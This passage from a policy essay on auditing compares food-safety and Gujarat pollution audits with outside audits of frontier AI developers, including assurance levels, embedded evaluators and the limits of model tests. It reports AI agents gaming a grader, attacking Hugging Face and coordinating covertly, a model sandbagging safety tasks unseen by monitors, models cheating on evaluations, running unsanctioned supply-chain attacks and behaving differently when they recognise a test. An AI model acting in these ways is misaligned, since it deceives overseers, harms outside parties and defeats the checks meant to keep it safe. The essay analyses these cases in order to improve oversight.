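Kellogg, one of the customers, told Congress that it had relied on AIB's audits of the Georgia plant in 2007 and 2008. Those audits mentioned none of the salmonella or hygiene problems that regulators later reported. Supermarket News puts the cost of Kellogg's recall at $65 million to $70 million. *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that Nestlé sent its own auditors to Kellogg's supplier in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it.

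Both buyers stood to lose money from bad peanuts, but only Nestlé did its own checks, so a financial interest in the truth was not enough. Restaurant Business' *Just how reliable are third party inspections* points out that private inspectors had no duty to tell the government what they found. Nestlé's audits therefore did not protect people who ate other companies' products. In 2015 a judge sentenced the peanut company's owner, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

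The audits of Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, failed in a different way. The auditors noticed important problems, but their standard gave them little weight. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) describes a House committee's findings. In August 2010 an auditor gave the farm a score of 95 per cent. When the owners asked how to make their operation safer, he advised them to replace their cooling equipment. They bought and converted a machine previously used for potatoes. It was hard to clean, and the FDA later named the processing equipment as a probable cause of the contamination.

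In July 2011 another auditor from the same firm gave the farm 96 per cent, a point more than its previous score. He noted that the farm had no hot water for washing hands and no antimicrobial in the water used to wash the melons. The year before, the farm had used chlorine in that water as one of its main controls.

That September the FDA took 39 samples at the farm and found listeria in 13. By January 2012 the official count was 146 people ill and 30 dead, and the final death toll was 33.

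The auditors said in their defence that they deducted points for breaking FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance. The FDA had only draft guidance for melons. "Guidelines are opinions . . . regulations are law," the president of the audit firm told the committee. The head of Primus Labs, which had subcontracted the work, said his firm checked clients against the industry's baseline and did not push them towards best practice.

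This fairly describes the audit's purpose, but shops relied on it for much more. Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) notes that retailers often use such audits to make sure the food they buy is safe. A percentage score makes the misunderstanding worse, because good marks for paperwork can outweigh a missing control. A HACCP plan avoids this by treating each critical limit as pass or fail.

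### Boar's Head: inspectors who saw the problems

The Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, kept running even though state inspectors recorded 69 violations there in the year to August 2024, including mould, insects and meat residue on equipment. The inspectors worked on behalf of the Agriculture Department and the company had no say in choosing them, so private auditors were not the problem.

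Listeria from the plant's liverwurst made 61 people ill in 19 states and killed ten of them. The department suspended the plant's operations at the end of July 2024, after investigators linked the illnesses to it. In September the company announced that it would close the plant indefinitely.

The inspectors had access and independence, they recorded what they saw, and their agency had the power to close the plant. But a plant usually responds to a violation by correcting it, and dozens of separate corrections never led anyone to conclude that the whole operation was unsafe. The department's rules allow it to suspend a plant for repeated violations but don't set a number at which it must do so, so officials can always give a plant another chance.

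### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

The three outbreaks cannot show whether auditors would be more honest if someone other than the companies they audit chose and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat requires many factories to submit a yearly audit with measurements of their air and water pollution. Each factory hired its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time). Proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

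The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the worst quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

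Near the end, the second team also checked some factories under the old system. For particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7 per cent of factories above the legal limit, but the second team found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had also placed 73 per cent of factories just under the limit, between three-quarters of it and the limit itself, where the second team found 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

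The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28 per cent cut. A few very dirty factories account for part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, but they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

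The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It did use those penalties, cutting off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might have achieved little if the regulator had routinely ignored them.

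The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it did not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't influence the choice. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors take work assigned by a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

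If a private auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes the private audits advisory, and that nobody has to publish them. The override helps protect against corrupt auditors, but it also lets a lenient official overrule an honest auditor, and few people would find out if the audit wasn't published.

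### Who should choose an AI developer's auditor?

An AI regulator could copy most of the Gujarat scheme. It could charge developers a fee, assign auditors itself, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. If the first auditor reported that a filter blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the second team measured 80 per cent, the regulator would have good reason to investigate the first auditor.

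Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy, as checked by a second team, works best for measurements. Much of an AI audit is judgement, such as whether a safety case has overlooked a way for the model to escape its test environment. Two competent auditors can disagree about that, and the regulator has no correct answer to check them against. The bonus would then reward agreement with the second team, and the only auditor who had noticed something new could lose it.

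Random assignment also needs a reasonably large pool of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and few outsiders have the skill to examine them, so a developer could often guess which auditor it would get. An auditor might also hope to work for the developer later, which conflict-of-interest rules would need to address.

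After Boar's Head, it would be unwise to give an AI regulator the power to refuse a release and trust it to use it. The law could list findings that automatically stop a release, such as outside testers defeating a critical safeguard, and require the regulator to publish its reasons before lifting the stop. Auditors should also have to send their findings directly to the regulator, so that a bad report can't stay in a customer's files as Nestlé's did.

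### Controls for unknown hazards

HACCP would suit some AI risks well, such as the theft of a model's weights. The control step could be a gateway that every copy must pass through to leave the company's servers, and the limit could be that no copy leaves without approval from two named employees. The gateway would log each attempt, staff would cut off access after a breach, and an auditor could read the logs. A company can write this plan because people understand how data gets stolen.

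Nobody knows what limit would control a model that acts against its developer's wishes, the way six seconds at 71 °C controls a hazard in food. A developer could still write a precise limit into its plan, and an auditor could accurately confirm that staff followed the plan every day, even if the limit had nothing to do with the danger. Jensen Farms scored 96 per cent under a standard that omitted a known hazard, and a standard for frontier AI is likely to omit hazards that nobody has identified yet.

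*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that when nobody can identify all the risks, the strictest standards should apply, as they do in laboratories that handle an unfamiliar virus. That is sensible for a virus because the laboratory can keep it in a sealed room while scientists study it, then relax the precautions if it turns out to be mild. An AI developer can do something similar before release if the test environment really is sealed. But every new frontier model is unfamiliar in some respect, so a regulator that followed this rule would put them all in the strictest tier.

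Europe's treatment of new foods suggests a narrower rule, under which only abilities or uses with no track record would need specific approval. The developer shouldn't decide what counts as new.

Even then, the regulator would miss some hazards. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that dangerous capabilities may emerge only after a model is in use. When food regulators discover a hazard late, they can limit the harm by tracing the bad ingredient and pulling the products that contain it, as they did with thousands of peanut products in 2009. An AI company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, so publishing them should require stronger evidence than selling access.

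## What an outside audit of an AI developer can examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as an outsider using deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Without the evaluation against standards, a company that claimed only to have thought about safety before a release would pass easily. The paper also grades audits by depth, to try to avoid a problem Kellogg faced. Kellogg relied on audits that missed the salmonella at its supplier's plant, and a score out of 1,000 gave it no way to tell how thoroughly the auditors had looked.

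The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Because a developer has many models at once, the audit would also cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions. An auditor who looks only at the public chatbot can correctly find that it is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would probably not have covered them.

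### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level tells readers how much they can rely on an audit's result. The last column gives the authors' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What a reader may conclude | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system, but took the company's statements largely on trust | Now |
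| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews across departments | Practice matched policy in the areas sampled, assuming the company wasn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company, barring highly sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
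| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

The first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that staff had followed the release procedure. Ruling out a large secret training run requires at least AAL-3, and only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a rival government.

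Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their dates for the top two levels assume that large investments would begin soon. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers and so have an interest in more auditing, but they acknowledge that AAL-4 looked infeasible when they wrote.

One rough estimate is that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. *Certified Safe* put the cost of a training run at $150 million in 2024. A $1 million audit is less than 1 per cent of that, so a frontier developer can afford the fee.

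An audit can also go out of date within days. If the developer connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter, the auditor's findings may no longer describe what customers are using. Under the proposed scheme, each certificate would therefore list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes.

### What each kind of access adds

Suppose a developer claims its model won't help anyone make a dangerous virus. An auditor who can only send queries can see the model refuse, but can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answer. The auditor could find out by testing a version without the filter.

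An auditor with access to the model's internals can train it further to see what a thief could get a stolen copy to do, and can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Partial access, often called grey-box access, might include the model's written reasoning and the probability it gave to each possible next word.

Training records and logs show whether virology papers were in the training data and whether the company reported only its most flattering results. They also help with a question that no test of a known model can answer, which is whether there is another model the auditor hasn't heard about. The auditor can compare what the hardware could have done with what the logs explain:

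unexplained compute = capacity × time − logged compute.

The cluster of 25,000 chips from the earlier example performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.2 × 10²⁶ in a year. If the logs account for 90 per cent of that, the remaining 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough for three secret training runs at the threshold where ControlAI would require a licence.

Auditors can interview employees to learn about problems that nobody wrote down and that inspecting the product would not reveal. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees checked parts of the aircraft on behalf of the aviation regulator. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39 per cent of these employees reported undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

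An auditor who visits the developer's premises can count the chips, observe whether staff follow the written procedures, and have casual conversations that are less likely in a scheduled interview. Unannounced visits make it harder for the developer to fix or hide problems beforehand.

Until recently, outside auditors could mostly only query a developer's models. For its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) also received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

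### Auditing a process and auditing a model

Process audits examine what people at the company did, which is mostly in the past and has left records, while model audits examine what the model would do, including in situations nobody has tried yet. This difference is the main reason confidence falls across the following four claims, the first two about processes and the last two about models.

The claim an auditor can most easily confirm is that the company has secured the model's weights against ordinary criminals. The auditor can list every place where the weights are stored, read the logs of every attempt to copy them, and hire professional hackers to try to steal them. If the hackers succeed, the claim is false. If they fail, some doubt remains, because an employee might still carry the weights out on a USB stick. The auditor would be much less confident if the claim also covered a foreign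 intelligence service.

An auditor can also check whether the company followed its own safety framework, the document in which it promises certain tests and safeguards. Even a perfect result shows only that the company kept those promises. The auditor has to rely on records that employees wrote and interpret words like "adequate". Sampling can also miss violations. If staff skipped a required test in 5 of 100 release decisions, an auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has a 32 per cent chance of seeing none of the five. A sample of 45 brings that chance below 5 per cent, but no sample will include a decision that the company left off the list.

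An auditor can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by getting the model to use it, but confirming that a model lacks one is harder. If the auditor's attempt fails, someone with better prompts, better tools or more time might still succeed. Readers can conclude only that this team, with this access, didn't find the capability.

The auditor can instead examine the developer's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A licensing authority could reasonably have sent back an application with these weaknesses, even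 though the review didn't show that the model was dangerous.

The claim that a model will not act against its developer is the hardest to audit. It concerns what the model would do with a real opportunity and no apparent oversight, and the model may be able to tell a test from that situation. Employees might tell auditors what a company is hiding, but auditors have no similar source for a model.

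Auditors can divide the claim into parts they may be able to check. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is examining four parts at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Even if all four are true, a model could still misbehave later in a setting nobody foresaw.

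Detection is the most promising area to audit, because people can test a monitoring system by trying to beat it. METR lists an October 2026 exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator would learn more by asking whether the developer would catch a disloyal model than by asking for an assurance that the model is loyal.

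### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

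Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

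The arrangement with METR is much better. Since October, six METR employees have had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. This goes beyond AAL-2 in some respects but falls short of AAL-3, where an auditor could examine anything, because Anthropic still decides what is off limits.

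OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for such behaviour. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

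These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

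The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a worse limitation, because auditors could reach a fairly firm answer on that question, but OpenAI has instead invited outsiders to work on the claim that auditors are least able to settle.

Employees also have to feel able to talk to auditors. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings give remaining employees a reason to be careful in interviews.

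### Too few auditors

CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Nobody seems to know how many people are qualified, and Brundage and colleagues want someone to fund a regular count. Their examples of specialist evaluators include METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, and government institutes in the United States and Britain.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six-person team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The team is three times the size of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's minimum of two inspectors for a nuclear plant, but a plant changes far more slowly than an AI lab.

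A shortage of time and people can make an audit less reliable, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rely heavily on automation as the field grows, so this problem is likely to get worse unless the agents improve.

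Universities are the obvious place to find more auditors, since many graduate students and professors already have the technical skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest training them in audit methods and letting them work under an experienced lead auditor. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also shrink the pool of auditors and make it harder for them to notice that one company is much more careless than its rivals.

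### Secrets, and what auditors may publish

Companies object that auditors could carry valuable information to competitors. They already take that risk with financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their security. Companies considering a merger often use a "clean team", whose members see both sides' secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on company laptops inside the building, with different auditors seeing different secrets. METR has a similar barrier at Anthropic. Its other researchers can't see the embedded team's work, even if they work with the company on other projects.

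An auditor can also test a model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where neither the auditor nor the developer can see the other's material. The auditor's questions need to stay secret because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, are still too slow for practical use at frontier scale.

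What auditors may tell the public depends on their terms with the developer. Reuters reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Under the terms Anthropic has since announced, it can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

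OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publicly disclose its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

A redaction does little harm if the auditor can confirm that it was justified. In its report on the four companies in early 2026, METR said that, except where noted, it had seen no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February report, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence that the report relied on.

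Deciding what to share with an auditor is difficult when the secret is itself the source of the risk. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Competitors would benefit from knowing how it works, but an auditor who monitors the model by reading its written reasoning needs to know that it exists. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details with METR, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, which leaves the decision with the company. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor who meets an unjustified refusal should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. A licensing authority could go further by reading the unredacted report itself and refusing the licence until the auditor had seen the missing information.

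## What tests of a model can and cannot show

In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had several OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures, and a regulator might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

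Passing a test proves that a model has a capability, but a model may fail because the tester didn't bring the capability out, which is called under-elicitation. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the whole frontier appears to move. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also described its network results as minimum capabilities.

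Models sometimes hold back during tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra quietly underperformed on some of OpenAI's safety research tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A tester who trusted those monitors could have mistaken the low scores for the limit of the model's ability.

A negative result means little unless the authority knows how hard the testers tried. An assurance level gives a rough indication of this, but the report should also state how much time and computing power the testers had, which tools they used, and whether they had a version of the model without safeguards.

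### What a run of clean trials is worth

By the 3/n rule used for drug trials, a tester who sees no failures in 10,000 independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that bound would still mean about 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. That is feasible for short questions that a program can mark, but for tests that cost $429 a run, the total would be about $1.3 billion.

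The bound is also too low when trials aren't independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios, runs each five times and sees no failures. If the 500 runs were independent, the bound would be 0.6 per cent. But if all five runs of a scenario always end the same way, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per cent.

Agents can also influence each other. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. When one agent discovered something, many others could use it, so counting their runs as separate trials would have been a mistake.

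The hardest condition to meet is usually that the trials resemble real use, because the tester has to guess what people will do with the model.

### Two models, two rankings

OpenAI tested Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, or about 630 and 1,350 per million tasks. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

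AISI got the opposite result. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity puzzle on specified machines. Most scenarios began with notes on a long series of failed attempts, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and the people, so the tested model could do no real damage. AISI ran each scenario five times, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off.

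The testers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, although the instructions did not authorise attacks on any outside software project. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, carried out none. Some runs reached their length limit before the model could finish an attack, so the rates might have been higher if the runs had been longer.

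Both rankings can be right. Judging by the flagged cases, OpenAI's simulation covered fairly ordinary office and software work, while AISI designed its scenarios to elicit illegitimate behaviour once a model's legitimate approaches had failed. AISI's 29.2 per cent is therefore not a forecast for everyday use, but a company that lets Astra work unsupervised on a hard problem with internet access should give it more weight than OpenAI's figure.

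The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, Astra carried out a full attack in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the number fell to 4 of 49, though the instructions now plainly ruled out those four attacks. So the test measured the model together with its instructions, and customers who write careful instructions would get a safer system.

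In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. The two older models never asked. A test that checked only whether a model asks before acting would therefore have ranked Astra safest of the three.

### Models that recognise a test

Souly and colleagues think the main weakness of their results is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour. Astra often wrote about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that they weren't. But some of its reasons were false. For example, it wrote that a string had 63 characters instead of the correct 64, and cited this as a sign of fakery, but the string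 did have 64. Its written justification may therefore not be what caused the attack.

The more common worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real opportunities but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of

0.1 × 10 per cent = 1 per cent.

Running a hundred times as many trials would only give them a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

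In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. This measure can miss a model that recognises a test but does not write that it has. The same limit applies to OpenAI's newer measurements for Astra, which cover written reasoning about how the model is graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI now separately identifies cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. This category is more useful to a regulator because a model can notice a test without behaving differently.

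Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. In the same month, however, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. Testers need to recheck a setup's realism for each new model, because a more capable model may notice clues that its predecessor missed.

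### When cheating decides the score

METR measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon". As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not how long the model can run. It is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The calculation fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

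where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For a strong model, the estimate of h depends heavily on a small number of very long tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task prohibits. The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

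| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

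The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know whether Sol can do an engineer's job should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about misuse might not, because a criminal doesn't care whether an attack follows the rules of a test. If a law had put models with a time horizon above 40 hours in a stricter tier, Sol's tier would have depended on how cheating was scored, so the law would have to specify the scoring method in advance.

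METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI, which is reasonable, but it means the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on its private information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change any of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

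AISI found that all five models it examined in cybersecurity tests cheated, at rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught and reported several incidents, so METR thought the monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

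### A capability that three testers found

OpenAI rated Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity in September 2026, after the model broke through the defences of a web browser and a hardened operating system in tests (OpenAI). A developer's own rating needs an outside check, and this one had two.

Irregular, a security firm, gave models realistic attack tasks on current software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on easy tasks of 14 per cent for Sol and 63 per cent for Astra. AISI provided the second check with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Sol failed every run, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. Three organisations using different tests had found the same jump from Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

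AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, and it was wrong. Since experts can misjudge what models will be able to do, any scheme that assigns a preliminary tier before training based on predicted ability could assign the wrong tier.

Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success wasn't luck. If the model's success rate is s, the probability of 12 successes in a row is s¹², which is 5 per cent when s is about 0.78. AISI can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model succeeds on this network more than about 78 per cent of the time. Testers need far more runs to rule out a rare failure than to demonstrate a reliable skill.

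This network differed from real ones in important ways. No human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off one of the usual protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks. The result would be a good reason to move a model to a stricter tier, but not a good basis for estimating how many companies criminals would use the model to attack.

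### What the logs showed after Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of an evaluation in which OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score and studied the grading system. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of the agents' effort to understand that system. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents eventually took part.

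A licence for release wouldn't have covered this evaluation, and even approval before internal use might have come too late. Shivam reports that agents had already begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they then broke into a series of systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing. They also exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. OpenAI now says that models with Astra's cyber skills need safeguards during development as well as before deployment. To prevent a similar attack, a regulator would need to require approval before training, or at the latest before the developer tests the model with reduced safeguards.

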